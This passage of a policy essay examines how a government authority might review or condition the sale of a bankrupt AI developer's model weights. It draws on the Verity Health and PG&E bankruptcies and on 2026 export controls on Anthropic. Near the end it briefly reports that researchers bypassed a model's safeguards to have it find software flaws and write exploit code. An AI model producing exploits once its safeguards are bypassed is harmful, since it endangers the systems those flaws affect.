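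### Who would hold the right

State attorneys general could start soonest, because they already appear in bankruptcy cases and supervise charities, but their demands might differ from state to state. A federal office could apply one standard and hire specialists, but it would be more exposed to pressure from the president. An independent commission whose members served fixed terms would be harder to pressure, but would take longer to set up.

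Whoever held the right would need expertise in both AI and bankruptcy, which rarely go together. According to an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, advisers in AI bankruptcies must assess model architectures, data origins and security as well as finances. It adds that clients are increasingly reluctant to pay for the time their lawyers spend learning the subject. An AI agency would have the opposite problem, since its engineers might have no experience with sale motions.

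*The Administrative State in Bankruptcy* (Ellias and Triantis, 2023) shows the harm that ignorance of bankruptcy can do. It compares how two public bodies handled the case of Verity Health System, a nonprofit that ran six California hospitals and filed for chapter 11 in August 2018. That December the court approved the sale of two hospitals to Santa Clara County for $235 million. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wanted the county to accept conditions his office had attached to the hospitals in 2015. He asked for a stay so he could appeal, and the judge refused, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals*.

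Ellias and Triantis conclude that the county succeeded because it hired bankruptcy lawyers and worked within the process, while Attorney General Becerra resisted it. The comparison is a little unfair to Becerra, because the county also had $235 million to spend. An AI authority could still copy the cheaper part of the county's approach by keeping a bankruptcy law firm on call.

The gap in technical expertise is harder to close. The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested a new Anthropic safeguard in June 2026, but the center would also need people who could judge a buyer's security. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a supervisor relies on the laboratory's staff to understand what it sees, and that the supervisor's experts have often worked for a laboratory or soon will. They recommend technical advice from outside the laboratory, disclosure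 of interests, and a waiting period before staff can move between supervisor and laboratory.

### What the authority could ask and decide

The authority would need to know who owned the buyer, where every copy of the weights was, who could access them, which safety staff would stay and how the buyer would pay them. In an auction, the seller could give the authority everything it gave the bidders. This would take little extra work, because the seller would already have collected the documents. It would also prevent a repeat of the states' complaint about Character.AI, that bidders had received safety information the court had not.

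The choice of test matters more. Under a narrow test, officials would ask whether the buyer could secure the weights, test the model, respond to incidents and fund this work for, say, two years. A public-interest test, like the FCC's, would catch more bad deals but give officials more room to bargain over other matters. The narrow test would also need to cover the buyer's plans, because a highly competent company might intend to publish the weights.

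Congress could also tie the test to general safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold each large developer's safety framework to minimum standards. If Congress adopted such standards, the authority could simply ask whether the buyer would meet them on the day it received the model.

Conditions are often more useful than a refusal, but the later Verity sales show how they can fail. In April 2019 the bankruptcy judge approved the sale of four more hospitals for $610 million, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Becerra did not consent until late September, and the sale then fell through. Bloomberg Law's *California Clears Way for Sale of Verity Hospitals, With Strings* (2019) reports that he required the buyer to keep the hospitals open for at least five years and provide set amounts of charity care.

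In 2020 another company, Prime Healthcare, agreed to buy St. Francis, the most valuable of the four. Verity objected to three of Becerra's conditions as too burdensome, and Becerra opposed the sale. The judge overruled him, according to Repertoire's *Verity Gets Green Light to Sell 384-Bed Hospital to Prime Healthcare* (2020). A state's power of consent may therefore be less secure in bankruptcy than the Bankruptcy Code's rules on nonprofits suggest. For AI, Congress would do better to create the right in federal law and forbid courts to approve the sale of a model free of the authority's conditions.

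The buyer can also agree to the duties in the purchase contract, which avoids an argument about whether bankruptcy has removed them. When AHMC bought Verity's Seton hospital in 2020, its contract committed it to honouring the California Attorney General's conditions until 13 December 2025, and the Attorney General later cited this commitment in a complaint. An AI contract should expressly let the authority enforce the buyer's promises and require any later buyer to make the same ones. Five years may be too long for a model, so the duties could end once much safer or more capable models are freely available.

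Both sides should be able to appeal quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest rules for an authority that can stop AI work, and several of these rules would suit a sale. The rules would specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and would let only an independent body extend an emergency stop. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, since an authority can fail by approving everything.

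OpenAI's agreement with California requires the Foundation to pay for outside experts. In a bankruptcy, the same rule would take money from creditors, so it would need a cap. A levy on all large developers would be fairer to creditors and would let the authority keep its experts between cases.

### A sale with an auction on day 50

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Fernhill, files for chapter 11 on day 0 and holds its auction on day 50, the same interval as in the Character.AI case. The sale hearing is on day 56, and the parties plan to close on day 60. Fernhill spends $1 million a day and will run out of cash on day 90. An investment firm with no safety staff bids $300 million. The next-best bid is $270 million, from a company with an experienced security team.

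The notice period could end at the auction or begin there, once the winner is known.

| Notice period | Notice due, if the period ends at the auction | End of the period, if it starts at the auction | Delay beyond day 60 | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Day 29 | Day 71 | 11 days | $11 million |
| 30 days | Day 20 | Day 80 | 20 days | $20 million |
| 60 days | 10 days before filing | Day 110 | 50 days | $50 million |

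A period that ended at the auction would not delay the sale, but the authority might spend most of it without knowing who would bid. With a 60-day period, Fernhill would also have to announce its plans before it filed. California imposed a similar but shorter requirement on the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which had to give 15 days' notice of its 2019 bankruptcy. Ellias and Triantis (2021), in *Government Activism in Bankruptcy*, think the requirement was probably unenforceable, but PG&E complied. For two weeks, it suffered the disruption of a bankruptcy without the court's protection from creditors.

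If the period began at the auction, the authority would have a real buyer to examine, but every option would delay the closing. The 21- and 30-day periods would cost less than the $30 million difference between the bids. The 60-day period would cost more, and Fernhill would run out of money 20 days before it ended.

If the authority has only a right to notice, it learns on day 50 that the winning bidder has no safety staff. It has ten days to question the firm, explain the danger and suggest whom to hire. This might work, since an investment firm may not know what it needs. If the firm refuses, the authority can only enforce whatever security laws already exist, and the sale closes on day 60.

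**A right to be heard** would let the authority put its evidence to the judge at the hearing on day 56, but it would first have to get the timetable changed. If objections were due seven days before the hearing, the deadline would be day 49, one day before the winner was known.

At the hearing, the authority could ask the judge to accept the lower bid, or to make the firm hire 12 of Fernhill's safety and security staff before it received the weights. Judging by Legal Reader's figures, Disney agreed to pay Character.AI's former staff about $1 million each per year, so the hires might cost $12 million a year. The judge could agree, but bankruptcy law would not require it. Creditors would ask why they should give up money to protect strangers. If the authority lost and had a right to appeal, it would need a stay by day 60.

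Under **prior approval**, the firm cannot receive the weights until the authority consents. A 30-day period gives the authority until day 80 to decide. It can require the firm to hire the twelve people, and can have an independent custodian hold the weights until they start work.

The authority could also refuse, but by day 80 Fernhill would have only ten days of cash left, and the other bidder would still need a review. The authority might then approve a poor buyer because the alternative would be a bankrupt company that could no longer pay the people guarding its weights.

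Reviewing the bidders before the auction would solve much of this problem. Fernhill could require them to submit safety plans by day 20, and the authority could approve or reject each one by day 50. Only approved bidders could win, so the sale could still close on day 60. The authority would have to review some bidders who then lost, but this would avoid weeks of extra uncertainty in which Fernhill's best staff might leave.

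Some bidders would miss the deadline. Character.AI chose its opening bidder on day 33, one day after the bidder was created. A 30-day review starting then would have ended on day 63, three days after Fernhill's planned closing. That delay would cost Fernhill $3 million, which seems a reasonable price for checking an unknown company.

### Lower prices and more expensive finance

Any rule that excludes buyers or adds to their costs can lower the sale price. If lenders expect this, they will charge developers more. Suppose Fernhill's lenders had seen a one-in-five chance of bankruptcy and expected the rule to reduce the sale price by 10%, as it would if the lower bidder won. Their expected loss from the rule would then be about 2% of the sale price, which seems unlikely to stop a promising developer from borrowing. An unpredictable rule could cost much more, because lenders would have to allow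 for a refusal that left no buyer.

Wu answers a similar objection, that reviewing buyouts would deprive companies of cheap capital. Wu accepts that some buyouts make struggling firms more efficient, and the review is meant to separate these from buyouts that are likely to fail. A complete ban would only encourage investors to find ways around it. An AI authority should likewise expect to approve most buyers.

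The higher price may also be partly misleading. If the investment firm can offer $30 million more than its competitor because it does not plan to pay for security, the creditors gain because other people bear the risk. Requiring both bidders to budget for security would lower the price but make the comparison fairer.

The Verity sales do not show how much conditions reduce prices. In the failed 2019 deal, St. Francis accounted for $420 million of the price. Prime's later offer had a net value of $350 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG conditionally approves sale of nonprofit hospital to Prime Healthcare*. The attorney general set conditions both times. Between the two offers, the first deal collapsed and the pandemic began, so the conditions may have had little to do with the drop.

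Finding no acceptable buyer would be worse than getting a low price. The authority would then need money and a custodian to keep the weights secure. The essay on Schneier on Security goes much further, arguing that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail in the financial markets, and run them as national laboratories. Public ownership would remove the risk of a careless private buyer, but it would give the government complete control over the models.

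### Political leverage

A company that urgently needs the government's consent may agree to things that no law requires. One example is the FCC's approval of Paramount's sale, which came with promises about bias and diversity programmes. PG&E's bankruptcy is a more detailed example.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with up to $30 billion of potential liability for wildfires. California law made it pay for any fire its equipment caused, even if it was not at fault, and the bankruptcy judge could not solve that problem. The state then passed AB 1054, which created an insurance fund for such fires. To use the fund, PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by June 2020, pay the victims in full, protect its customers from higher bills and keep its expensive clean-energy contracts. It also needed the state's utility regulator to approve its reorganisation plan and review its board.

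California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wanted more, so he hired bankruptcy lawyers, objected in court and threatened a public takeover. According to CalMatters, PG&E filed a revised plan two days after one such threat, saying it had "taken to heart the governor's concerns". The final settlement included a process for taking away PG&E's operating licence if it caused further serious fires. Ellias and Triantis note that the utilities serving Los Angeles and San Diego gained access to the same fund without giving the state nearly as much influence.

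Many people would approve of what Newsom obtained. *Bankruptcy and the State* argues that this kind of government involvement generally fits bankruptcy theory, because bankruptcy law usually gives way to regulation. Ellias, who advised the California State Senate on the case, and Triantis are more cautious, warning that governments can use a bankruptcy to avoid the checks of ordinary lawmaking, which gives the people affected more time and more ways to object. They also point out that PG&E's judge had no special expertise in wildfire risk.

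California at least put its main terms in a public statute, which the federal government did not do when it imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. On 2 June, an executive order had created a voluntary process for reviewing models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

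The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives said the threat was overstated. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the controls in court. The department restored access for some vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

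By then, Anthropic had agreed to terms that no statute required, including early government access to its models, computing power for joint research, and work towards an industry-wide security standard. Some of these terms probably make the models safer. But the department did not say what would justify reimposing the controls. In August, five senators asked the administration which standards it applied and how a company could challenge its decisions.

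The lack of criteria also makes it hard to rule out other motives. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the government over limits on military use of its models. There is no clear evidence that the dispute influenced the export controls, but without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the public could easily check whether it did.

Other companies faced similar uncertainty. The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *What Should Be Done* argues that even the administration didn't know what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. OpenAI itself had written in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI. This principle supports a test that a legislature has adopted in advance much more strongly than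 it supports terms that officials negotiate with one company.

These cases did not involve the sale of an AI developer, but a developer running out of cash would be in an even weaker position than Anthropic. A right to appeal would not fully protect it. Anthropic could have sued, but its main products would have stayed offline in the meantime, and a bankrupt company has even less time to wait.

The statute could therefore let officials ask only for conditions that address a specific failure to meet the safety test, and make any other promise unenforceable. It could also require the authority to publish its reasons and every commitment it obtained, with only security details removed. Creditors, competitors and legislators could then object even if the company stayed silent.

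Congress could go further and let a court make the final decision. The authority could delay a sale for 30 days, but to block it would have to prove to a judge that the buyer failed the statutory test. This would leave officials less room to bargain, because a company with a suitable buyer could expect to win. The judge might know little about AI, but could appoint a technical expert. The judge would also be deciding only whether a particular buyer could protect a particular model, not what AI policy should be.
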